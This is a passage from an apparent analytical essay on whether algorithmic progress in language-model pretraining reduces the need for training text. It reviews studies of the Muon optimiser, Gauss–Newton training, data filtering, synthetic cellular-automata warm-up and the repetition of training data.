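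Weak baselines are still a problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a variant of Muon with a changing weight decay and found that comparisons without proper tuning overstated its benefit roughly tenfold. The small benefit that remained grew with model size, the opposite of the trend Wen and colleagues found. However, the paper tested only three model sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters.

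Muon's updates stay the same size even when the gradients are tiny, so it can overshoot near the end of training. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) uses this to explain why Muon is typically fast only early on, and suggests switching to AdamW for the last stretch. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls, so they compare only finished runs. The figure of 48 to 52% may therefore be too favourable, because it comes from points along the training curves.

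The more careful measurements are consistent with a saving of 10 to 30% of the tokens. This improves both sample efficiency and compute efficiency, but the gain is not large compared with the growth in computing power. Compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, so a 30% saving, or about 1.4-fold, is worth about two and a half months of growth.

### Operations, hours and repeated text

Fewer operations do not always mean less training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two image classifiers with both Muon and AdamW. Muon did better in every main comparison at equal data. But AdamW was ahead on the language models at equal training time, because updates in the reference version of Muon took over half of that time. Muon was also more sensitive to poor settings. With a randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall was 13.7%, compared with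 7.5% for AdamW.

One reason may be that the overhead, given by the formula 5n/B, grows as batches shrink. Another is that computing a Muon update requires the whole matrix, while AdamW can update any slice of the parameters wherever it is stored. Khona and colleagues therefore wrote software that gives each chip complete layers. Good implementations can keep the overhead per step below 10%, according to earlier work cited by Wen and colleagues, but using a large model doesn't guarantee this. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which covers image generators of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

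The saving in text is also limited. Wen and colleagues found that the relationship between training loss and loss on unseen text was much the same for every optimiser. This suggests that Muon learns faster from a text but does not generalise better from it. A developer who has run out of new text and is already repeating the old could probably reach the same loss with AdamW in a few more passes, so Muon would mainly save compute.

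### Gauss–Newton training

Muon corrects only roughly for the shape of the loss. The Gauss–Newton method does it much more thoroughly. Near the current parameters, it treats the model's outputs as a linear function of the parameters, but keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This gives a bowl-shaped approximation to the loss, and the method jumps to the bottom of the bowl. The update Δw solves

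(JᵀHJ)Δw = −g,

where J holds the rate at which each output changes with each parameter, H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and g is the gradient.

The matrix JᵀHJ has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 150 million parameters, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store, so a solver has to approximate the answer iteratively, using many passes through the network. One step therefore takes far more computation than a step of AdamW or Muon.

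*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) applied full Gauss–Newton training to models of up to 150 million parameters to measure how much is lost by using approximations that need less compute. The full method needed 5.4 times fewer steps than strong baselines such as SOAP and Muon. If the batch size stays the same, that means 5.4 times less text in a single pass, but the reduction is smaller if the method uses larger batches to reach that step count. Total compute would fall only if each step took less than 5.4 times as much computation as a baseline step, which a solver that makes many passes per step cannot achieve.

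Gauss–Newton training currently saves steps by using more compute, the kind of trade-off Knoche expects. But Abreu and colleagues also tried a version that treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers, and it did nearly as well as the full method. The layer-by-layer problem is much smaller. If somebody finds a way to solve it with little compute, most of the fivefold reduction in steps could become an improvement in both sample and compute efficiency. Further gains from optimisers therefore remain possible, even if Muon has already achieved the easiest ones.

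### Filtering and the text it throws away

A data filter scores each document and keeps only the best, so the model trains on fewer and better tokens. This saves text if one counts only the tokens used in training, but not if one also counts those the filter discards.

Suppose a filter keeps a fraction f of the raw text, and each kept token counts as q effective tokens, where an average raw token counts as one. The developer then needs 1/q as many training tokens, but each one takes 1/f raw tokens to produce, so the raw text needed changes by a factor of 1/(fq). If reaching a target loss takes 100 billion unfiltered tokens, a filter with f = 0.1 and q = 2 reduces the training tokens to 50 billion and halves the training compute, but the developer has to collect 500 billion raw tokens.

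For the filter to save raw text as well, fq would have to be more than 1. If the values of the tokens simply add up, that is possible only when the discarded text makes the model worse. Some web text, such as spam or garbled pages, may well do that, but a filter that removes nine tenths of the web also removes a lot of text that is merely dull and does no harm. So a strict filter usually saves compute but uses up the stock of human writing faster.

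The scoring also takes compute. If the scoring model has P parameters, it takes about 2P operations per raw token, so the total for each token the filter keeps is

6N + 2P/f.

When the filter keeps a tenth of the text, scoring with a model one tenth the size of the trained model raises total compute by a third compared with training alone. Scoring with a model as large as the trained one raises it to more than four times as much. Developers can reduce the extra compute per trained model by using very small classifiers or by training many models on the same filtered text.

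In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) measured this trade-off for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Once they counted the compute spent on selection, the most sophisticated methods were almost never the best use of a compute budget, and methods that used less compute usually did better. Selecting examples by a model's loss on them was worthwhile only if the model being trained was about five times as large as the model selecting the data. For selection by gradients, the ratio was about ten.

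How strictly to filter data also depends on how long training will last. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this for models trained on images and captions. A small set of excellent examples is best for a short run. In a longer run, the model learns less each time it repeats those examples, so a looser filter that lets in more variety does better.

More recent work on language models has found that strict filters stay useful for longer than this might suggest. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared a heavily filtered dataset with the unfiltered one it came from, which was ten times as large. With some changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over the filtered set beat a single pass over the unfiltered one. Both models processed about the same number of tokens, so training took about the same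 compute. The filtered run used a tenth as much distinct text, but the developer still had to collect the full dataset to filter it.

### Warming up on cellular automata

Knoche's example of a method that improves both sample and compute efficiency is a warm-up on simulated grid patterns, from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, with each cell's next state depending on its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used 12 by 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. For each training sequence, they created a new update rule, which was a tiny neural network with random weights that takes a three-by-three neighbourhood of cells as input. They then applied the rule to a random starting grid and recorded how the grid changed.

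Many random rules produce dull results, such as a grid that freezes. To remove these, the researchers compressed each sequence with gzip, which shrinks repetitive data a lot, and kept only sequences whose compressed file was more than half the original size. They cut each grid into two-by-two patches and treated each patch as a token, which gives a vocabulary of 10,000. Each grid becomes 36 tokens plus two markers, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 successive grids. An ordinary processor can generate the full dataset in minutes.

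The model first learns to predict the next token in these sequences. Since every sequence follows its own hidden rule, the model cannot memorise an answer and must infer the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers then replace the embedding table and output layer with randomly initialised ones, keep all the other weights, and train on text as usual.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model warmed up on 164 million automata tokens, then trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text, ended with a perplexity of 13.82, compared with 14.66 without the warm-up. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this 5.7% improvement is a drop of about 0.06 in loss. The gains were similar for mathematics and computer code. In the largest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens reached the final loss of the model without the warm-up 1.6 times faster, counting the warm-up tokens.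 That would save about 38% of the tokens, using a warm-up less than 0.2% as long as the main training.

Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. After the warm-up, the models had 22 times as many attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Warming up on 164 million tokens of automata also worked better than warming up on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

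### A change of initial weights

In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that most of this gain depended on how the experiment initialised the model's weights. They used the released code to repeat one of the original experiments, with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text. The warm-up improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original, a difference they attributed to details they had to guess.

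They then reduced the standard deviation of the random numbers that initially fill the embedding table from 1, the value in the original code, to 0.02, a common choice for this kind of model. The model without warm-up improved by 9.0%, more than the warm-up had ever improved it. The warmed-up model improved by less, and the two ended up indistinguishable. So the original comparison had a weak baseline, the same problem that Wen and colleagues found with optimisers.

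Lee and colleagues had considered whether better starting weights could explain their result, and the revised version of their paper includes two checks. A 400-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 17.83 without the warm-up and 16.32 with it. Giving a fresh model the simple statistics of the warmed-up weights lowered perplexity only to 17.77, and starting from a hand-designed pattern of attention weights lowered it only to 17.81, which rules out those two explanations. Neither check made the initial embeddings smaller, though, so they do not address the later finding. Two of the original researchers, Dan Lee and Seungwook Han, advised Stern's team, and their suggestion to try AdamW in the warm-up phase improved the warm-up results.

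Stern and colleagues also found a problem with how earlier studies compared automata with real text as warm-up data. Those studies gave the real-text warm-up its own learning-rate schedule and reset the optimiser before the main training. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, this reset raised the final loss, which may partly explain why the automata looked better than real text.

### Equal compute and extra compute

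A method that saves both data and compute should still help when its compute comes out of the same budget as the main training. Stern and colleagues tested this by giving 1%, 5% or, in one setting, 10% of a fixed compute budget to the warm-up and the rest to real text. Besides automata, they tried warming up on strings of matching brackets, an invented language of declarations and references, and computer code. In most tests, they tuned the settings, including model size, separately for each method.

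Warm-up never gave a lower loss than ordinary training. With plenty of text and the largest of three budgets, 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, the ordinary model scored 0.8733 bits per byte (another measure of loss). A 5% share for automata gave 0.8765. A 1% share gave 0.8751, which may be no different from the baseline given the spread between runs. A bigger test with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens also showed no benefit. A small warm-up does little harm, but the 38% saving did not appear in these tests.

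The result was the same when text was scarce. With only 100 million tokens of real text, the model did better when the whole compute budget went on repeating them than when part of it went on a warm-up. This was a mild test of scarcity, because the best ordinary model had about 561 million parameters, and at that size a budget of 10¹⁸ operations allows only about three passes over the text. Stern and colleagues note earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text. Nobody has yet shown whether a warm-up helps after dozens of passes, when further repeats teach the model very little.

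The results change if the warm-up uses extra compute and the amount of real text stays fixed. Stern and colleagues tested this with a 336-million-parameter model, and the table lists the warm-up length that worked best in each case.

| Real text | Best automata warm-up | Best bracket warm-up | Lower loss than the best model without warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 500 million | 20 million | Yes |
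| 100 million tokens | 500 million | 1 billion | Yes |
| 1 billion tokens | 100 million | 5 million | No |

With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the warm-up helped even with the best choice of initial weights, so the model learns something useful about language from the synthetic data. With a billion tokens, the warm-up helped only models with worse initial weights.

After the correction, Knoche's example shows only that extra compute can lower the loss reached with the same real text. At 100 million tokens of text, the best automata warm-up has the model process six tokens for every real one, although each synthetic token takes somewhat less compute because the synthetic vocabulary is smaller. The benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of current models. The equal-compute test suggests that even at 100 million tokens, a developer with compute to spare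 would do better to train on the real text again.

The correction gives Knoche's wider argument only weak support. A gain that seemed to have no downside turned out to have one, but a single failed shortcut is little evidence of how many others exist. The change that replaced it, smaller initial embeddings, improved perplexity by 9% without any extra text or compute.

The benefit of warm-up data may fade partly because models forget it. Stern and colleagues found that a model's predictions of automata, brackets or code began to get worse as soon as it moved on to ordinary text. Making the same material 5% of every batch prevented the forgetting but did not reliably improve the model's predictions of text.

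### Warm-up in larger models

A month before Stern's paper, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues reported in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) that warm-up helps much larger models. They trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and judged them by their average score on ten standard tests. Their main warm-up was a language of interleaved brackets, in which the model has to match each closing bracket to an earlier opening one.

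In the best case, a 3-billion-parameter model with the warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens, or a quarter of the text, and used about 1% of the full run's compute. At 7 billion parameters the average gain was smaller, 0.6 points instead of 1.3, but still positive at every point measured.

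Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran the same number of warm-up steps on real text, which made almost no difference, so extra compute does not explain this result. Among the other synthetic tasks they tested, cellular automata helped about as much as brackets, while removing duplicates from a list lowered scores by 7.2 points. The tasks that worked all require the model to find a specific earlier position in a sequence, and the warmed-up models got better at retrieving earlier words from long passages. They did not get reliably better at grammar, which earlier researchers had thought was the source of the benefit.

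The saving varies a lot with the training text. The 21-billion-token figure comes from the mixture where warm-up helped the 3-billion-parameter models most. The average gain at the same size was zero on another mixture, made for the OLMo 3 models. Most of the experiments were single runs, though the researchers repeated the main 3-billion-parameter comparison three times.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. Yamaguchi and colleagues claim higher test scores but not lower loss, and a warm-up that improves retrieval could raise scores on questions about a long passage while barely changing the average prediction. But Stern and colleagues also found no gain on a set of 22 tests with their 881-million-parameter model. The studies also differ in that Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same scheme for setting the initial weights throughout, the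 choice that undid the automata result. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter comparison with several initialisation schemes, and reporting loss as well as test scores, would show whether their saving of a quarter of the text is real or the result of another weak baseline.

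## Which cost past algorithmic progress has cut, and why the gains shrink

Once researchers tune both optimisers well, Muon saves perhaps 10 to 30% of the tokens. Estimates of progress across the whole field are much larger. By one estimate, reaching a given performance took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2014. But most of these estimates measure compute, and a large fall in compute does not show how much less text a model needs.

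### Parameter efficiency and data efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated progress by adding time to the single-pass scaling law. They replaced the number of parameters and the amount of text with effective quantities that grow as methods improve:

N_eff = N × e^(pt)

U_eff = U × e^(dt)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/U_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, p is the growth rate of parameter efficiency and d is the growth rate of data efficiency. A newer model therefore behaves like an older one with more parameters and more training text. The researchers collected published results and chose the values of p and d that best predict each model's loss from its size, amount of training text and date.

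Because compute is about 6 × N × U, compute efficiency grows at the rate p + d. Suppose progress makes each parameter equivalent to P old ones and each token equivalent to D old ones. The compute-optimal recipe for a given loss still needs the same effective model size and effective text, so the developer can make the model P times smaller and use D times less text, which cuts compute by a factor of P × D. Better data efficiency therefore saves both text and compute, while better parameter efficiency saves only compute. A developer can use some of the gain in parameter efficiency to save text instead by keeping the model large, but only within the limits on model size described earlier.

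The same growth in compute efficiency can therefore come from different mixes of progress in parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If parameter efficiency doubles every 12 months and data efficiency every 24, compute efficiency doubles every 8 months. It also doubles every 8 months if the two rates are swapped. Over nine years, however, the text needed falls about 23-fold in the first case and 512-fold in the second.

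### What past results can and cannot separate

In a study of image recognition for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a model of this type to about a hundred image classifiers. They found that over 75% of algorithmic progress helped researchers use compute more effectively, and a minority helped them use data more effectively. Better algorithms, by their estimate, had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed about 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

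For language, Ho and colleagues analyzed the scores of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Extending that rate over nine years gives the factor of 22,000. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain.

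Their data are a weak basis for dividing that gain between parameters and text. The researchers ranked thirteen versions of their formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version, in which both kinds of efficiency grow, came fifth. Otherwise identical versions in which only parameter efficiency or only data efficiency grows came sixth and ninth, respectively. This ranking favours parameter efficiency, as in image recognition, but only slightly. Developers who train larger models usually also use more text, and both have risen over time, so a better score in 2022 could come from better use of either. Only models with unusual proportions, such as a very large one trained on very little text, would separate the two.

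The total rate of progress is also uncertain. Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

### Gains that grow with compute

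Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the total gain by measuring its parts. They removed one innovation at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. They tested changes to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and several parts of the network. Most of these reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding generous estimates from the literature for untested innovations still left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

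The missing gains seem to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The largest of these changes was replacing the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, with the transformer, which can access every earlier token directly. In these experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

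A difference in scaling exponents produces this pattern. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as a/C^x with the old method and as b/C^y with the new one, where y is larger than x. The new method matches the old one's loss at compute C while using less compute by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/y) × C^(1 − x/y).

For example, if x is 0.07 and y is 0.10, the measured gain grows as C^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even without new algorithmic improvements.

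The second such change came when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. The two recommendations nearly agree at the small scales Kaplan and colleagues studied, but they diverge as compute grows. The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues divide the total efficiency gain when they extrapolate to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

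| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older division of compute | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected division between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All of these together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's algorithmic progress was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

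The LSTM runs stop about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget, so the estimates depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The two changes still account for most of the total when the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multipliers could easily change. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

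The rival explanation, a steady flow of new inventions, fits the historical data about equally well. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula with exponents that change over time, and these predicted the results about as well as the version they chose.

### What these gains did to the need for text

One of the two large gains, the correction of Kaplan and colleagues' advice, made sample efficiency worse. Their advice had led developers to train models that were too large on too little text. By the corrected Chinchilla constants used earlier, a recipe that uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary for this reason has a model about 14 times larger than the compute-optimal recipe for the same loss, and uses roughly a quarter of the text. Correcting it therefore raised the text needed nearly fourfold. This moved developers along the frontier in the opposite direction from the one Knoche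 expects them to take next. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which recipe many of the historical models followed, so the size of the real effect is uncertain.

It is harder to tell how much training text the transformer saves, because the experiments measured compute. If its 352-fold gain were split evenly between smaller models and less text, the text needed would fall by a factor of about 19. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, cut compute by about another factor of two, by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues adopt. They do this by reducing the arithmetic per token, which need not save any text.

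### Better algorithms or better data

Others argue that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made this case early, but noted signs that real algorithmic advances, such as Muon, had begun to contribute more. Ho's newsletter article finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

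Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with different combinations of open training recipes and open datasets, taking one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered selection from the wider web). Comparing losses would have been unfair because the training text varied, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, the newest dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

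Gundlach and colleagues give data a much smaller role. They cite a large comparison of web datasets in which most historical datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, although one newer dataset's creators claimed a factor of ten. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. A filter that favours educational pages can raise scores on knowledge questions a lot without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. In Patel and Han's own results, The Pile, a diverse collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

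Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare, and that large models can train on mediocre text without much harm. They also note that many changes to the model made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. A small-scale comparison of compute shows little or none of that benefit.

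Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, takes a position between the two. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes explains this 600-fold fall as the product of four factors: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient software and 8 for better data. Byrnes chose the last three numbers so that the product would equal 600, so the breakdown shows only that the account is possible.

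When models are judged by what they can do, better data seems to explain past progress at least as well as better algorithms do. This makes it less likely that progress will keep reducing the amount of text that training needs. Patel and Han describe progress from better data as consuming a finite stock, and most of their collections are different selections from the same web crawl. Like the strict filters in the previous section, this kind of progress usually uses up raw text faster.

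### Savings in time

Some reported progress reduces neither the text nor the arithmetic needed for training. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Byrnes notes that the contestants gained 9% in 2024 by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. A faster library processes the same tokens in less time. A speedrun record can therefore come from fewer tokens, less arithmetic per token or better use of the chips, and only the number of tokens is relevant to sample efficiency.

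Byrnes argues that software improvements to chip utilisation have a ceiling, since a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity. These improvements can also be double counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who sees more compute at constant utilisation would count that gain twice by multiplying it by the growth in compute.

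Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, suspects that this inflates an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was raising efficiency about fourfold a year. Amodei said companies regularly find improvements, most of them around 1.2-fold, some around twofold and a very few around tenfold.

### Mistakes that researchers can correct only once

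Gains may shrink for several reasons, and the evidence for them varies. The clearest case is the split of compute between model size and training text. When developers were far from the best split, correcting it reduced the compute needed for a given performance several-fold. Near the best split, that compute barely changes with the split, so further adjustment can save almost nothing unless the optimum itself moves.

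Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the benefit of the correction keeps growing with scale, though it stays below tenfold over much of the range that developers use. They measure this benefit against a recipe that developers have since abandoned, so a company that already trains its models in the right proportions gets no further savings as the benefit grows.

### Overlapping gains and stronger baselines

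Improvements also overlap. If two changes make training more stable, for example, the one added second has less instability left to fix. Both teams that measured improvements separately and together found a large overlap.

| Experiment | Product of the separate gains | Gain measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues: changes from an LSTM to a modern transformer, at small scale | 21.7× | 7.9× |
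| Patel and Han: 2019 to 2025, recipe and text | 44× | about 15× |

The figure of 15 comes from compounding their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year over six years. Patel and Han call the two sources of progress mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. When the gains are measured in compute, though, about two thirds of the expected multiple was missing in each experiment. These findings can both be true, since equal steps in test score need not correspond to equal multiples of compute. The shortfall is good evidence that gains shrink as they accumulate, at least in small models.

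Gains also shrink when the baseline is better tuned, as happened with Muon and the automata warm-up. Gundlach and colleagues mention that researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, for training transformers, until later work with the right settings found only a very small gap. These cases are weak evidence that the field is running out of improvements, because overestimated gains would be just as likely in a field with plenty left to discover.

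The choice of baseline can create or remove an apparent slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with their own methods from a few months earlier, which would remove most of this distortion from their internal figures.

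### Whether the easy gains came first

Knoche's argument relies most on the assumption that researchers find the easy improvements first, which is also its hardest assumption to test. Some of the evidence fits it. The transformer dates from 2017, and no other change on Gundlach and colleagues' list saved nearly as much. Most of the others they measured saved less than a factor of 1.5.

The Chinchilla correction fits less well. It needed no new kind of network and could in principle have come much earlier than 2022. Byrnes suggests that it came late because the mistake it corrected did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding the mistake took many large experiments. If other valuable changes help only at scale, researchers will find them in the order that their compute budgets allow, and some large gains may come late. Some of these changes might look harmful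 in small tests.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had changed pace by letting its rate differ before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was faster in every case, though usually only slightly, and they warn that the test is too weak to detect modest changes. The results show no sign that progress was running out before 2023. However, they may not reflect a steady supply of new ideas, because the growing advantage of the transformer would produce the same pattern.

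Byrnes thinks that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best they can do within a given approach, and sees modest support for this in the history of language models. But Byrnes also expects a different approach to need far less compute and rely much less on training data. On that view, known methods could have little room left to improve and still be far from the best possible methods.

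### Faster progress in 2026

The strongest evidence against exhaustion is that pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

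Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Pretraining improved again in the next few models, although anyone who saw these figures at the end of 2025 might well have concluded that improvements had run out. The shape of the loss curve could be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens during that time. The curve also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than from more compute or more text.

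Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that pretraining methods new in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute.

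Much of the recent gain came after pretraining, however. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, with almost identical pretraining losses of 0.902 to 0.904. Their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index are 127, 142.5 and 149. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks by rewarding success. Anyone looking for progress only in pretraining would have missed this gain, and could have mistaken a change of method for the end of progress.

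METR's study of Anthropic also counts against a general slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and found no strong diminishing returns. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. A large increase in research effort can keep total gains rising even if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

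None of these figures separately measures how much unique text training needs. A company can cut its compute several-fold while using more text, as developers did when they adopted the Chinchilla correction. The evidence from 2026 weakens the claim that compute savings are running out, but it doesn't show whether training needs any less human writing.

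## Training repeatedly on the same text

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again, which needs no new text but takes more compute. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model still learns from the repeated text.

### What a second pass can and cannot teach

The model adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch, so it learns many patterns only partly in one pass. A second pass lets it learn them better, but can't teach it facts that the text never mentions. Repetition also reinforces quirks the model has picked up from the text, such as typos, mistakes and chance wording. After enough passes, this harm outweighs the benefit and the model overfits, meaning that its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises.

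Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, analyse a simple learner that has many separate facts to estimate. Suppose the text mentions a fact m times, each time with a random error of variance σ². Let S be the square of the true value, and let x be how far the learner has moved from knowing nothing (0) to matching the text exactly (1). The expected squared error is

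S(1 − x)² + (σ²/m)x².

Each pass raises x, and raises it faster for facts that appear often in the text. As x rises, the first term (what the learner has yet to learn) shrinks and the second (the noise it has absorbed) grows. If a fact appears once and σ² equals S, learning it halfway halves the error, but learning it fully returns the error to its starting value. If the fact appears ten times instead, learning it fully leaves 10% of the original error, barely more than the minimum of 9%. Repetition is therefore safest for patterns that already appear many times in the text.

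Real models behave similarly. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Loss on unseen text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger models reached that point sooner when trained on the same amount of text.

The effect of repetition also depends on the order of the repeats and the kind of text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that replaying each chunk several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. After 16 passes, a small model trained on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while one trained on books was still at its lowest.

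### The four-pass rule

Most developers' rule of thumb for repeating text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Their largest model had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Both runs used the same compute, but the run with repetition needed only a quarter as much text.

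To describe longer runs, they assumed that each repeat teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repeats gives approximately

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)),

where r is the number of extra passes after the first and R* is a constant they fitted at 15.4. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.6. However long training lasts, the total never exceeds 16.4 times the real text.

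The estimate of 15.4 for R* is not very secure. The full formula also discounts the parameters of models that are too large for their text. When Muennighoff and colleagues dropped this discount, R* fell to 2.9, which would make four passes worth only about 2.9 passes of new text. The formula also assumes that extra passes can be useless but never harmful. The researchers excluded runs whose loss had risen when they fitted the formula, and it underestimates the loss of runs that went as far as 44 passes.

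### A ceiling that depends on the model and the text

Qin and colleagues keep the same curve but let R* vary. In the symbols used here, with T′ for the number of derived tokens (D′ earlier), their law is

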